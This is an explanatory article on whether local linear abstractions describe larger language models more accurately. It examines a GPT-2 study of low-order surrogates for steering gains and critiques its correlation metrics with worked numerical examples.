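# Whether larger neural networks are easier to describe locally

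## Local abstractions, scale and the question

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of a neural network do and how they interact to produce its outputs. Many researchers expect this work to get harder as networks grow. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) question that expectation in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*. They write in their discussion section that much current work treats scale as increasing both capability and opacity, but that their own result suggests greater scale may also make a network's internal dynamics more regular. They studied three sizes of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and found that a small linear model predicted the effect of interventions inside GPT-2 more accurately as the size of GPT-2 increased.

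Scale here means the number of parameters, which are the numbers a model learns during training. A model's width, depth, training data and computation often grow with its parameter count, but they are separate quantities. Opacity means how hard it is to predict and explain a model's behaviour from its internals, across all the inputs that matter.

The view that Nettasinghe and Joseph describe appears in several papers. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) calls scalability arguably the most significant barrier in the field, because the complexity of potential circuits grows exponentially. Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, points to the thousands of attention heads in a 70-billion-parameter model and argues that the expressiveness that makes attention powerful also makes it opaque. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from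 the Inside*, write that the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it risks widening with scale. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) is more guarded and leaves open whether techniques that work on narrow behaviours and smaller systems will carry over to the largest models. These passages argue from the number of parts or the pace of the field, whereas Nettasinghe and Joseph compared how well one kind of description fits a small network and a large one.

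### The transformer and its residual stream

A language model takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each possible next token. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens: for each token it computes a weighted mix of information from that token and the ones before it. The second part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, applies the same nonlinear function to each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to what was already there. With h for the vectors of all the tokens, one layer computes

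h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Since layers only add, the vector at any depth equals the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a channel through which all layers pass information. The stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The two equations omit layer normalization, a rescaling step that most transformers apply before each part. Barez and colleagues defend the omission by arguing that, for a fixed input, normalization is close to a linear operation that neighbouring weights can absorb, apart from one scaling factor.

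The additive form also makes experiments simple. A researcher can add her own vector to the residual stream at some layer, run the remaining layers, and observe the output. When the goal is to change the model's behaviour, this is called steering.

### Layers as time steps

Physicists describe a moving system by its state and a rule that gives the next state. The same description fits a transformer if the residual stream is the state and each layer is one time step. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) traces the analogy to the form of the update. Each layer adds a function of the old state to the old state, as does each step of Euler's method, the simplest way to follow a differential equation in small steps. The change of the residual stream from layer to layer is the model's depth dynamics. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer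 Dynamics*, studied it in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and found the motion low-dimensional for a stream of 4,096 dimensions. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) treats each layer-to-layer change as approximately linear.

Nettasinghe and Joseph define the state as the last token's vector alone. They hold the other tokens' vectors fixed and study how changing the last one changes the next layer's output. This map is still nonlinear, so they get a linear description by taking its Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives that describes how a small change in a layer's input changes its output.

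A layer with a residual stream of only two numbers, x and y, is enough to show what this involves. Suppose the layer computes

x′ = x + ½xy

y′ = y + ½x²

At the input (1, 2), the output is (2, 2.5). The Jacobian there has rows (2, 0.5) and (1, 1), so x′ rises by 2 for each unit of x and by 0.5 for each unit of y, while y′ rises by 1 for each unit of x or y. If both inputs increase by ε, the Jacobian predicts a change of (2.5ε, 2ε), but the true change is larger by ½ε² in each coordinate.

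| ε | Predicted change | True change | Error, as a share of the true change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.25, 0.20) | (0.255, 0.205) | 2% |
| 0.5 | (1.25, 1.00) | (1.375, 1.125) | 10% |
| 1 | (2.5, 2.0) | (3.0, 2.5) | 18% |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (7, 6) | 31% |

Increasing the perturbation tenfold increases the absolute error a hundredfold, from 0.005 to 0.5 in each coordinate. The error also depends on the perturbation's direction. If only y changes, the prediction is exact at any size, because both formulas are linear in y when x is fixed. Someone who tested this layer only along y would conclude that it was linear.

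Dropping dimensions causes a different kind of error. Suppose a second layer applies the same formulas starting from (2, 2.5), where the Jacobian has the rows (2.25, 1) and (2, 1). A small push ε on x alone changes x by 2ε and y by ε after the first layer, and changes x by 2.25 × 2ε + 1 × ε = 5.5ε after the second. A description that keeps only x leaves out the part of the effect that passes through y and predicts 4.5ε, which is 18% too low however small ε is. The number of dimensions that a simplified linear model keeps is called its reduced order. It was 32 in the GPT-2 experiment, so a mismatch there could come from curvature, discarded dimensions, or both.

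### What a local abstraction is

A local abstraction is a simpler model of a network's internal computation, intended to apply only near one input or to one narrow task. Its fidelity is how closely its predictions match the full network's. A fidelity score means little without knowing how it was measured. Local abstractions take three main forms in the literature.

A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to stand in for the network when someone wants to predict the effect of an intervention. The linear surrogate of Nettasinghe and Joseph has, at each layer, the form

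r′ ≈ Ar + bu

where r is a list of 32 numbers that describes how far the state has moved from its normal path, u is the strength of a vector that the experimenter adds at that layer, and A and b come from the Jacobian after projection onto 32 directions. The first direction stands for a concept. It is the difference between the average last-token states of two classes of text, for example favourable and unfavourable reviews. The authors choose the other 31 to cover the directions into which a push along the first one spreads, so as to catch detours like the one through y. They call the surrogate "deliberately local": it approximates the network around the path that a given prompt produces, and they do not offer it as a law for transformers in general. It also makes no attempt at explanation in words. Nothing in the method requires the 31 additional directions to mean anything to a person.

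Circuits are closer to an explanation. Researchers treat the network as a graph whose nodes are components, such as attention heads and MLPs, and whose edges are the flows of information between them. A circuit is a subset of this graph that they claim carries out a particular task. The best-known example completes repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, a small transformer can predict C with two attention heads. The first records at each token which token came before it, and the second uses that record to find the token that followed the first B. Elhage and colleagues worked this out in two-layer models with attention but no MLPs, when GPT-3 already had 96 layers with both.

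To find circuits, researchers replace a component's activations with those from a corrupted version of the input and measure how much the output changes. They can do this over a whole dataset, to find a circuit for a task, or on a single prompt. Barez and colleagues give the usual standard for a faithful circuit. It must be necessary, so that removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient, so that the behaviour survives when corrupted activations overwrite everything outside it. They add that in practice a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

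A circuit made of whole MLPs is hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. This led researchers to build replacement models, in which some of a network's components are swapped for more interpretable ones trained to imitate them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored one such component, the transcoder, which imitates an MLP using a wider layer with only a few units active at a time. These units are called features, and many correspond to something a person can name. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to features that feed into the MLP outputs of several layers, and used them to replace all the MLPs of an 18-layer language model. On prompts chosen to exclude the easiest predictions, the most likely next token in their largest replacement model matched the original model's half of the time.

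A local replacement model adds back whatever the features failed to reproduce on a single prompt and keeps the attention patterns fixed, so its outputs on that prompt match the original network's exactly. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, a family that includes the Jacobian, and like other such approximations it loses accuracy away from the point where it was made. When they perturbed both networks, the changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), and the discrepancies grew over the following layers. An exact match on a prompt is therefore weak evidence that the abstraction will predict the effect of an intervention.

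Fixing the attention patterns also leaves part of the computation unexplained, as Ameisen and colleagues show with a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after a second "Aunt". Their method traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain how the model came to attend to that word, which is the interesting part. The linear surrogate also holds the rest of the context fixed, so a high score applies only to a network with much of its usual variation removed.

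### "More accurate" at what size

Any of these abstractions becomes more accurate if it may become larger. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for the graph of features behind one prompt, an acronym to complete, which they cut down to different sizes. Their completeness score measures roughly how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features in the graph, with the rest coming from errors and discarded nodes. It was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.83 with 137, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. All four graphs describe the same model on the same prompt. A comparison between a small network and a large one has to hold something constant, and the claim that abstractions become more accurate with scale changes its meaning with the choice:

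- At a fixed size, the larger network gives a lower error when both descriptions have, say, 32 dimensions or 50 nodes.
- At a proportional size, the larger network gives a lower error when its description may grow along with it, for example to 3.2% of the width in both cases.
- At a fixed error, the larger network needs a smaller description to reach the same accuracy.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these can differ. It compares a small model, with a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions, to two possible larger ones, P and Q, each with 4,000. The table gives the error of the best linear surrogate at several reduced orders.

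| Reduced order | Small model | Large model P | Large model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 20% | 10% | 35% |
| 64 | 12% | 9% | 20% |
| 128 | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| 512 | 1% | 5% | 2% |

At order 32, P has half the error of the small model, so measuring only at that order would suggest that scale helps. P also has less error when the order grows in proportion to the model, with 8% at order 128 against the small model's 20% at order 32. But to keep the error to 5% or less, the small model needs order 128 and P needs order 512. Q has more error than the small model at every order in the table, and it needs order 64 to reach the 20% that the small model reaches at order 32. Q does better only in the proportional comparison, with 10% against 20%.

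The proportional reading is the easiest to satisfy. If extra dimensions never hurt, a larger network that does better at a fixed size must also do better when its description may grow. The fixed-size and fixed-error readings are more closely tied, and they give different results for P only because its error curve crosses the small model's between orders 64 and 128. A study at a single order cannot detect such a crossing. Nettasinghe and Joseph compared model sizes at order 32, so they tested the fixed-size reading at one point. Which reading matters depends on how the description is used. Someone who has to inspect it cares about its absolute size, since 3.2% of a very wide network is still many directions.

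### Global complexity and the hypothesis

Nettasinghe and Joseph describe the larger model as globally more complex yet locally better captured by a compact surrogate. They assume the greater global complexity and report no measurement of it. Global complexity can be defined here as the length of the shortest description that reproduces a network's behaviour over all inputs to a set accuracy. A function can be more complex than another globally and still be simpler locally, as two functions on the interval from 0 to 10 show. The first is x², which a single short formula describes everywhere. The second is a chain of 1,000 straight segments, each 0.01 wide, with irregular slopes, so describing it takes 1,000 slopes. Yet for a step of 0.001 from the middle of a segment, a linear approximation of the second function is exact, while a linear approximation of x² has a small error.

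With a step of 0.1, the slope at the starting point may predict x² better than it predicts the chain. The error for x² is then 0.01, but the step along the chain crosses about ten corners, so the starting slope is of little use for predicting where it ends. An accurate description of one segment also leaves the other 999 undescribed. That matters for the field's aims because *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network partly as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs.

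The GPT-2 result suggests the hypothesis that as a neural network grows, a local abstraction of fixed size predicts its response more accurately, even though the network as a whole takes longer to describe. The comparison assumes the same kind of input, size of perturbation and measure of fidelity. Nettasinghe and Joseph claim this regularity only within the models they tested, and leave open whether it extends to other model families.

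## The GPT-2 experiment with linear surrogates

Nettasinghe and Joseph tested the three smallest of OpenAI's four GPT-2 models. In each model, they added a small vector to the residual stream before a given layer and measured how much a score at the end of the network changed. Repeating this for every layer gives a gain curve, which plots the change in the score per unit of perturbation against the layer where the vector was added. They then computed the same curve from a linear surrogate of reduced order 32 and compared the two.

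### Tasks and prompts

The score tracks a concept, such as whether a text is favourable, so each experiment starts from texts in two labelled classes. The ten tasks come from public datasets. Four use reviews (Amazon, Yelp, IMDB and the film-review set SST-2) labelled favourable or unfavourable. Three use tweets labelled for irony, hate speech or offensive language. The other three use toxic online comments, yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and pairs of sentences labelled by whether one follows from the other (MNLI).

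Every review prompt ends with the added words "Overall, I feel", so all four review tasks share the same last token, while tweets and comments end wherever their writers stopped. The surrogate describes only the last token's vector, so the review tasks start from more uniform conditions than the tweet tasks. The four review tasks also test nearly the same concept, so an average over the ten tasks rests on fewer than ten independent tests.

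Each task uses three non-overlapping sets of prompts, with equal numbers from both classes. When the dataset is large enough, 400 prompts per class are used to define the concept, 200 per class to build the surrogate, and 200 per class only to measure the full model. No prompt is used both to build the surrogate and to score it.

### Building the surrogate

The authors compute the concept direction separately at each depth. With mₖ⁺ and mₖ⁻ for the two classes' average last-token vectors before layer k, it is their difference scaled to length one:

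vₖ = (mₖ⁺ − mₖ⁻) / ‖mₖ⁺ − mₖ⁻‖

Next they take a prompt from the second set, run the model undisturbed, and record the path of the last token's vector through the layers. At each point on this path they use the Jacobian Jₖ of layer k. In GPT-2-large, Jₖ has 1,280 × 1,280 entries, about 1.6 million. They never compute the full matrix, because they need only its products with certain vectors, which automatic differentiation gives directly.

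They then choose the other 31 directions at each depth by tracking how a push along the concept direction vₖ changes as it passes through the layers. Random directions would mostly be wasted, since a random direction in a space of 1,280 dimensions is nearly at right angles to any particular vector. A unit push along vₖ leaves layer k as Jₖvₖ, which lies partly along the next concept direction and partly elsewhere. The following layer turns it into Jₖ₊₁Jₖvₖ, and so on. If every layer had the same matrix, these products would span what mathematicians call a Krylov space. They adapt this idea to layers with different matrices. They average the pushes over 128 prompts, carry the averages forward through averaged Jacobians, remove the part along the next concept direction, and turn what is left into perpendicular vectors of length one.

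Let Pₖ be the matrix whose 32 columns are vₖ and these 31 vectors. The large Jacobian then shrinks to a 32 × 32 matrix Aₖ and a column bₖ of 32 numbers:

Aₖ = Pₖ₊₁ᵀ Jₖ Pₖ

bₖ = Pₖ₊₁ᵀ Jₖ vₖ

The directions are the same for all prompts of a task, but Aₖ and bₖ come from the Jacobians on one prompt, so each prompt has its own surrogate. The reduced order fixes only the surrogate's width, so its size still grows with the number of layers. Each Aₖ has 1,024 entries, which gives about 12,000 entries for the surrogate of the 12-layer GPT-2 and about 37,000 for that of the 36-layer GPT-2-large.

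The predicted gain follows by multiplication. For a model with n layers, a push before layer k changes the final score by

gₖ ≈ c Aₙ ⋯ Aₖ₊₁ bₖ

per unit of push. Read from right to left, bₖ carries the push through layer k, the matrices carry it through the remaining layers, and c, a row of 32 numbers, reads off the score. The authors compute a whole gain curve for each prompt and average the curves afterwards. The order matters because averages and products do not commute. If two successive layers both have a gain of 1 on one prompt and 3 on another, the products are 1 and 9 and their average is 5, whereas multiplying the average gains gives 2 × 2 = 4.

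The two-number layer from the previous section, x′ = x + ½xy and y′ = y + ½x², can illustrate the whole calculation. In a stack of three such layers that starts at (1, 2), the states before the layers are (1, 2), (2, 2.5) and (4.5, 4.5). The concept direction is x at every depth, and the score is the final value of x. A surrogate of order 1 keeps only x.

| Push enters before | True gain | Gain predicted at order 1 | Shortfall |
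|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 29.1 | 14.6 | 50% |
| Layer 2 | 11.8 | 7.3 | 38% |
| Layer 3 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 0% |

Pushes that enter early have more layers in which to spread into y, and the surrogate loses the part that spreads each time. A push that enters just before the final layer cannot take this indirect route, so the surrogate gives the correct gain for it.

### Measuring the gain in the full model

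To obtain the true curve, the authors add 0.1vₖ to the last token's vector before layer k, run the remaining layers, and record the score. They repeat the run with 0.1vₖ subtracted. They average both scores over the held-out prompts, take the difference, and divide it by 0.2. In general, for a push of size ε,

gₖ = (mean score with +εvₖ − mean score with −εvₖ) / 2ε

Measuring on both sides removes much of the curvature. In the two-number layer at (1, 2), a push of ε on both coordinates changes x by 2.5ε + ½ε², and the opposite push changes it by −2.5ε + ½ε². The squared terms cancel in the subtraction, so the formula returns exactly 2.5 for any ε, even ε = 2, where the Jacobian's prediction for a single push was 31% off. Only cubic and higher odd terms can affect the measured gain. Steering a model involves a push in only one direction, which keeps the squared term, so agreement on this measure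 doesn't establish that the response to steering is linear.

### Agreement in the three models

The authors use two correlations to measure how well the predicted curves match the measured ones. Pearson's correlation is 1 when one curve is an increasing linear function of the other. Spearman's correlation uses only ranks and is 1 when the layers rank in the same order on both curves. For each model and each of three random seeds, the authors compute both correlations for each task and average over the tasks, then summarise over the seeds.

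| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width | Order 32 as a share of width | Mean Spearman | Mean Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 12 | 768 | 4.2% | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2-medium | 355 million | 24 | 1,024 | 3.1% | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2-large | 774 million | 36 | 1,280 | 2.5% | 0.995 | 0.997 |

The figures for GPT-2-large are very high, and overfitting cannot explain them, because the authors derive the surrogate from Jacobians and adjust nothing to match the measured gains. The surrogate also does better on the largest model, even though it uses the smallest share of the model's width there.

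The rise is uneven, however. Going from GPT-2 to GPT-2-medium doubles the layers and nearly triples the parameters but adds only about 0.04 to the Spearman correlation and 0.06 to the Pearson. More than four-fifths of the total increase comes in the step to GPT-2-large. The trend also varies across tasks, so the reported steady improvement holds only for the averages. These numbers could come from a gradual effect of scale, a threshold somewhere between 355 and 774 million parameters, or some peculiarity of one network. The three seeds cannot separate these possibilities because OpenAI released only one set of weights per size, so every seed uses the same three networks. If scale had no effect and each network had its own level of agreement, three networks would still fall in rising order one time in six.

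### Steering with the surrogate

The authors also used the predicted gains to plan interventions at several layers at once. They define an intervention's energy as the sum of the squared strengths of its pushes. If the surrogate is right, the lowest-energy way to reach a given change in the score is to push at each layer in proportion to that layer's gain. They built this schedule from the surrogate of GPT-2-large, then searched in the full model for the smallest overall strength that reached the target. This schedule took less energy than standard choices such as pushing equally at all layers or only at the last one.

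This confirms that the surrogate ranks the layers usefully, but it is a lenient test of the gains themselves. Since the authors find the overall strength in the full model, a surrogate whose gains are all half the true values yields the same schedule and the same energy. Errors in the relative sizes of the gains also have little effect. In the three-layer example, the order-1 surrogate misses half of the largest gain, yet as long as the response stays linear, its schedule needs only 1.5% more energy than the best possible one. Equal pushes at all layers need 53% more. Single-layer schedules are also at a disadvantage whether or not the surrogate is accurate, because energy is a sum of squares and is lower when the effort is spread out. With 36 equal gains, a single-layer push would need 36 times the energy of an even spread. The control results come from GPT-2-large alone, so they do not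 bear on the trend with scale.

### Where the surrogate's errors come from

The surrogate holds every token's vectors fixed except the last token's. This simplification loses no accuracy because GPT-2 uses causal attention, in which each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. A push on the last token therefore cannot alter any other token's vector at any later layer. The last token's attention weights can still change, unlike those in the local replacement models of Ameisen and colleagues. However, the surrogate cannot predict the effect of a push on an earlier token.

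Linearity costs nothing either if the push is small enough. For an infinitesimal push on a single prompt, the chain rule of calculus gives the gain as

gₖ = c Jₙ ⋯ Jₖ₊₁ Jₖ vₖ

where c now reads the score from the full vector. This equation is exact for any differentiable network, large or small, trained or untrained. With all dimensions kept, the surrogate would reproduce it. A score of 0.997 is thus no evidence that GPT-2-large has become linear in some way that GPT-2 has not. The experiment tests how much accuracy remains after projection to 32 dimensions, with a push of finite size and with different prompts for prediction and measurement.

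Projection discards part of the perturbation after every layer, and these losses can compound. If each layer kept 99% of the relevant effect, a perturbation applied before the first layer would retain 89% of it after 12 layers and 70% after 36. Depth alone should therefore lower the score of GPT-2-large's surrogate, which makes its high score more notable.

Projection is a less clear explanation for the low scores of the smaller models. A push can enter at 12 layers in GPT-2 and at 24 in GPT-2-medium. At any depth, the averaged pushes from all earlier layers therefore span at most 12 or 24 directions, which can fit within 32 dimensions. If the Krylov basis contains all of these directions, projection loses none of the average behaviour, and the errors must come from the size of the push or from differences between prompts. GPT-2-large has 36 layers where a push can enter, so the same basis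 could be slightly too small.

The finite push has a limited effect on the measured gain, because the squared terms cancel and the leading error grows with ε². Making the push ten times smaller reduces that error a hundredfold. If the last token's vector has a length in the tens, a push of 0.1 is less than 1% of that length.

Differences between prompts affect the results in two ways. The 32 directions come from averaged Jacobians, so on a prompt whose Jacobians are unusual, more of the push falls outside the space they span. The authors also predict from one set of prompts and measure on another, so the two average curves would differ somewhat even if the surrogate were perfect on each prompt.

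Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, measured how much Jacobians vary between prompts in Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. They took 50 Jacobians at each layer and compared the directions that dominate their output, on a scale where 1 means that two Jacobians share them fully. Similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in between, and even for prompts about the same subject it was only around 0.5 in the middle layers. If Jacobians vary as much in the smaller GPT-2 models and less in the largest, this alone could produce a trend in the scores. The published correlations cannot show whether that happened, because they combine all three sources of error.

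### What the correlations leave out

Neither correlation depends on the size of the predicted gains. Suppose the true gains at four layers are 2, 4, 6 and 10. If a surrogate predicts half of each gain (1, 2, 3 and 5), both correlations equal 1. They also equal 1 if every prediction is too high by 100 (102, 104, 106 and 110). In the three-layer example above, where the largest gain came out at half its true value, the Pearson correlation is 0.9996 and the Spearman correlation is 1.

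The problem also occurs in practice. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses a first-order formula to predict how strongly a push along each of 14 directions changes a model's behaviour, relative to a push along the difference of class means. The correlation between the predicted and measured curves was between 0.91 and 1.00 in all six cases examined. For LLaMA and Qwen, the predicted values were also about right when the behaviour was truthfulness. For Gemma, they were too low throughout, which the correlation did not reflect. These curves run across directions instead of layers, but a GPT-2 surrogate could fail in the same way.

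Smooth curves can also correlate strongly when their shapes differ. The numbers from 1 to 36 and their squares have a Pearson correlation of 0.97 and a Spearman correlation of 1, although the numbers rise steadily and the squares accelerate. If gains in a model mostly rise or mostly fall with depth, a surrogate that captures only this trend will score well.

The correlation also depends on how much the true gains vary between layers. Suppose that a surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 1 across layers and are unrelated to the true gains. If the true gains also have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation will be about 0.71. If their standard deviation is 10, it will be about 0.995. A model with a flat gain curve therefore gets a lower score than a model with a steep one, even when the errors are the same size. For this effect alone to raise the correlation from GPT-2-medium's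 0.74 to GPT-2-large's 0.997, the spread of the true gains would have to increase about twelvefold. Steeper curves could explain part of the jump, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it.

Flat curves also make rankings unstable, since a tiny error can swap two layers with nearly equal gains. The authors treat another measure, the overlap between the layers with the highest predicted and measured gains, as secondary because many layers can share a broad plateau of high gain. The same instability affects Spearman's correlation, though less severely.

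A more basic limit is that both curves are averages over many prompts, and the prompts behind the prediction differ from those behind the measurement. No score in the study measures how well a prompt's surrogate predicts the gains on that prompt. If the gains on two prompts are 3 and −1, and their surrogates predict −1 and 3, the predicted average is correct although each prediction is off by 4. Averaging over 400 prompts shrinks errors that vary independently between prompts by a factor of 20. The hypothesis about local abstractions concerns accuracy around one input, so the GPT-2 study supports it only indirectly, through averages.

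Dividing the mean absolute error in the gains by the average size of the true gains, separately for each prompt, would avoid most of these difficulties. This relative error would be 50% in the example with halved predictions, where the correlation is 1.

### Whether scale causes the rise

Even if the correlations measured fidelity perfectly, three models from one family would not be enough to establish what causes the trend. Width and depth both increase from GPT-2 to GPT-2-large, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, which may differ. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's loss falls in inverse proportion to its depth. They attribute this to layers that do similar work and average out one another's errors. If deeper models divide the same work among more layers, neighbouring layers will have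 similar gains and the gain curve will be smoother. This would make the curve's shape easier to predict for a reason that has little to do with the number of parameters.

The curves also differ in length, with 12, 24 and 36 points. A correlation over 12 points is imprecise. For a single 12-point curve with a Pearson correlation of 0.68, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.90, and it understates the uncertainty because neighbouring layers are not independent. Averaging over ten tasks narrows the range. Short curves make the score noisier but don't lower it much, so they are more likely to explain the small difference between GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium than the jump to GPT-2-large.

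The models also differ in the relative size of the perturbation. A fixed perturbation of 0.1 is a smaller fraction of a longer vector, and vectors with more coordinates tend to be longer. If the typical coordinate had the same size in all three models, the last token's vector would be about 1.3 times as long in GPT-2-large as in GPT-2, and the leading error from the finite perturbation would be about 60% as large. That reduction is too small to explain why the shortfall from a perfect Pearson correlation falls from 0.32 to 0.003. The lengths may differ by more than this, though, because every layer adds to the stream and GPT-2-large has three times as many layers. Skifstad and colleagues divide their errors by the average size of the activations at each layer so that layers with different scales can be compared. A comparison between model sizes needs a similar correction for the perturbation.

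The smaller models may also represent some of the concepts poorly. The MNLI task requires GPT-2 to tell whether one sentence follows from another. If it can barely do so, the difference between the two class averages will mostly reflect chance differences between the texts. The resulting concept direction would mean little and could change erratically from layer to layer. Its gain curve might be flat or irregular, and the correlation would fall even if the Jacobians were no harder to approximate. Larger models would then score better because they have learned the concepts.

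An untrained control would help separate the effects of training from those of the architecture. Because GPT-2's layers only add to the residual stream, part of any push passes through unchanged. If the layers add little, the Jacobian stays close to the identity matrix, and the gain before layer k is roughly the cosine between vₖ and the final concept direction. A surrogate could predict that gain without capturing any of the layers' computation. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, by Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. They found a similarity score of 0.99, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship, between the vectors of successive layers in several families of models, including GPT. The score fell when they removed the part that passes through unchanged, because the layers' own outputs are small.

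Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, found that training Pythia, a family of open language models, makes each layer stretch perturbations more, while the directions that successive layers stretch become less aligned. He also notes that scaling down the layers' contributions at initialisation is one way to stabilise transformers. If deeper models start with smaller contributions per layer, untrained networks could already show a trend with size. Nettasinghe and Joseph report no run with random weights that would rule this out.

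The comparison also leaves out GPT-2-XL, the fourth member of the family, which has about 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Its width is 1,600, so 32 dimensions would be 2% of the total. The correlation for GPT-2-large is already 0.997, which leaves almost no room for a further rise, but testing GPT-2-XL could still show whether the high score persists. A fall back to 0.8 would suggest that GPT-2-large is the exception.

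The authors kept the prompts for prediction and measurement separate, and they used the same procedure, tasks and reduced order for all three models. To check robustness, they also varied the perturbation over eight values from 0.01 to 0.5. This sweep can show whether agreement depends on the choice of 0.1, and at the smallest value any error from using a finite perturbation should nearly vanish. The sweep does not address the confounding of width with depth, the absence of random-weight models, or the insensitivity of correlations to magnitude.

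The paper's stated conclusions are also narrower than its title suggests. It describes the surrogate as a tool for designing interventions that researchers must then validate in the full model, and it explains that the main figures come from GPT-2-large because the linear approximation is strongest there. The University of Iowa lists the paper as a preprint posted on 13 March 2026, and no direct replication or published critique of its scaling result appears to exist.

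## Linear approximations measured in other models

Several research groups have measured how linear other language models are, including models about ninety times the size of GPT-2-large. To show an effect of scale, a study would need the same measurement from several sizes of one model family, because models from different families also differ in training data and layer design. Few of these studies make that comparison, and none of those few measure how well a linear model predicts the effect of an intervention.

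### A linear map that reproduces one output

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, wrote the output of a language model as a sum of matrices applied to its input. If x₁, …, xₙ are the vectors of the input tokens and y is the vector from which the model predicts the next token, then

y = J₁⁺x₁ + … + Jₙ⁺xₙ

He tested six families of open models, up to a compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The error was about a millionth of the spread of the values in y with 32-bit numbers, and about a thousandth with 16-bit numbers.

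Golden calls the matrices detached Jacobians. His method works because the nonlinear steps in these models multiply a linear function of the input by a factor that also depends on the input. Normalization divides a vector by a measure of its size. Attention multiplies linear functions of the tokens by weights computed from the tokens, and the activation functions in the MLPs contain a similar product. Golden fixes each factor at its value for the given text and differentiates the remaining linear function.

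In the two-number layer from the earlier sections, x′ = x + ½xy and y′ = y + ½x², detaching at the input (1, 2) fixes the y in xy at 2 and one x in x² at 1. The layer becomes linear, with x′ = 2x and y′ = ½x + y, and still gives the correct output for that input, (2, 2.5). The table compares this detached matrix with the ordinary Jacobian.

| Quantity at (1, 2) | True value | Jacobian | Detached Jacobian |
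|---|---|---|---|
| Output, as matrix times input | (2, 2.5) | (3, 3) | (2, 2.5) |
| Change in output per unit of a small push on x | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 0.5) |
| Change in output per unit of a small push on y | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (0, 1) |

The detached Jacobian reproduces the output but gets the effects of pushes wrong, while the ordinary Jacobian does the opposite. Golden reports the same pattern in language models, where the ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the outputs and the detached one was nearly exact only at the input he computed it for.

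The match at that input follows from algebra, so it holds for networks of any size, with trained or random weights. The remaining error depends on the number format. For any function with output y at a nonzero input x, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² reproduces that output. Because the match holds at every size, it cannot show whether larger networks are easier to describe locally.

The singular values of the detached Jacobian, the amounts by which it stretches its principal directions, can differ between models. Golden plotted them for two sizes each of Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, and found that a few were much larger than the rest in every model. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest output directions in Llama 3.2 3B correspond to plausible next words such as "most" and "one". The singular values depend partly on which factors he chose to fix, though. In the two-number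 layer, fixing the x in xy instead of the y gives x′ = x + ½y, a different matrix row with the same output at (1, 2).

### One linear map for many inputs

An older line of work fits a single matrix to many inputs at once. In May 2024, Razzhigaev and colleagues collected the vectors of many tokens before and after a layer, centred them, and scaled each collection to a total size of 1. With X and Y for the two collections, their linearity score is

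score = 1 − min ‖XA − Y‖²

where the minimum runs over all matrices A. This asks for more than local linearity, since the same A has to serve every token.

Even so, a layer can reach the 0.99 mentioned earlier just by adding little to the residual stream. If it adds a vector one-tenth as long as the one it receives, setting A close to the identity matrix leaves a squared error of about 0.01, even if the added vector is completely unpredictable.

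Comparing models of different sizes would require a correction for width, because the formula fits A and scores it on the same tokens, and the number of entries in A is the square of the width. If X and Y were unrelated, the expected score would be roughly the width divided by the number of tokens. With 10,000 tokens, that is 0.08 for GPT-2, 0.13 for GPT-2-large and 0.41 for a model with 4,096 dimensions. Scoring on held-out tokens would remove this advantage for wider models. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) still uses the measure, applying it separately to the text and image tokens of multimodal models, with and without the pass-through part.

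Razzhigaev and colleagues also followed several models through training. The average linearity of the full stream fell gradually during pretraining in every model they examined. Fine-tuning on a specific task raised the linearity score computed without the pass-through part. They report this rise for three sizes of GPT-2, one of the few comparisons within a model family. When they fine-tuned the models to rate answers, the score rose by 0.092 in GPT-2, 0.085 in GPT-2-large and 0.038 in GPT-2-XL. On a small inference task called CB, the larger models had the larger rises, with 0.004, 0.025 and 0.028 respectively. These figures are changes, so they don't indicate which size was more linear before fine-tuning.

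### How many directions survive all the layers

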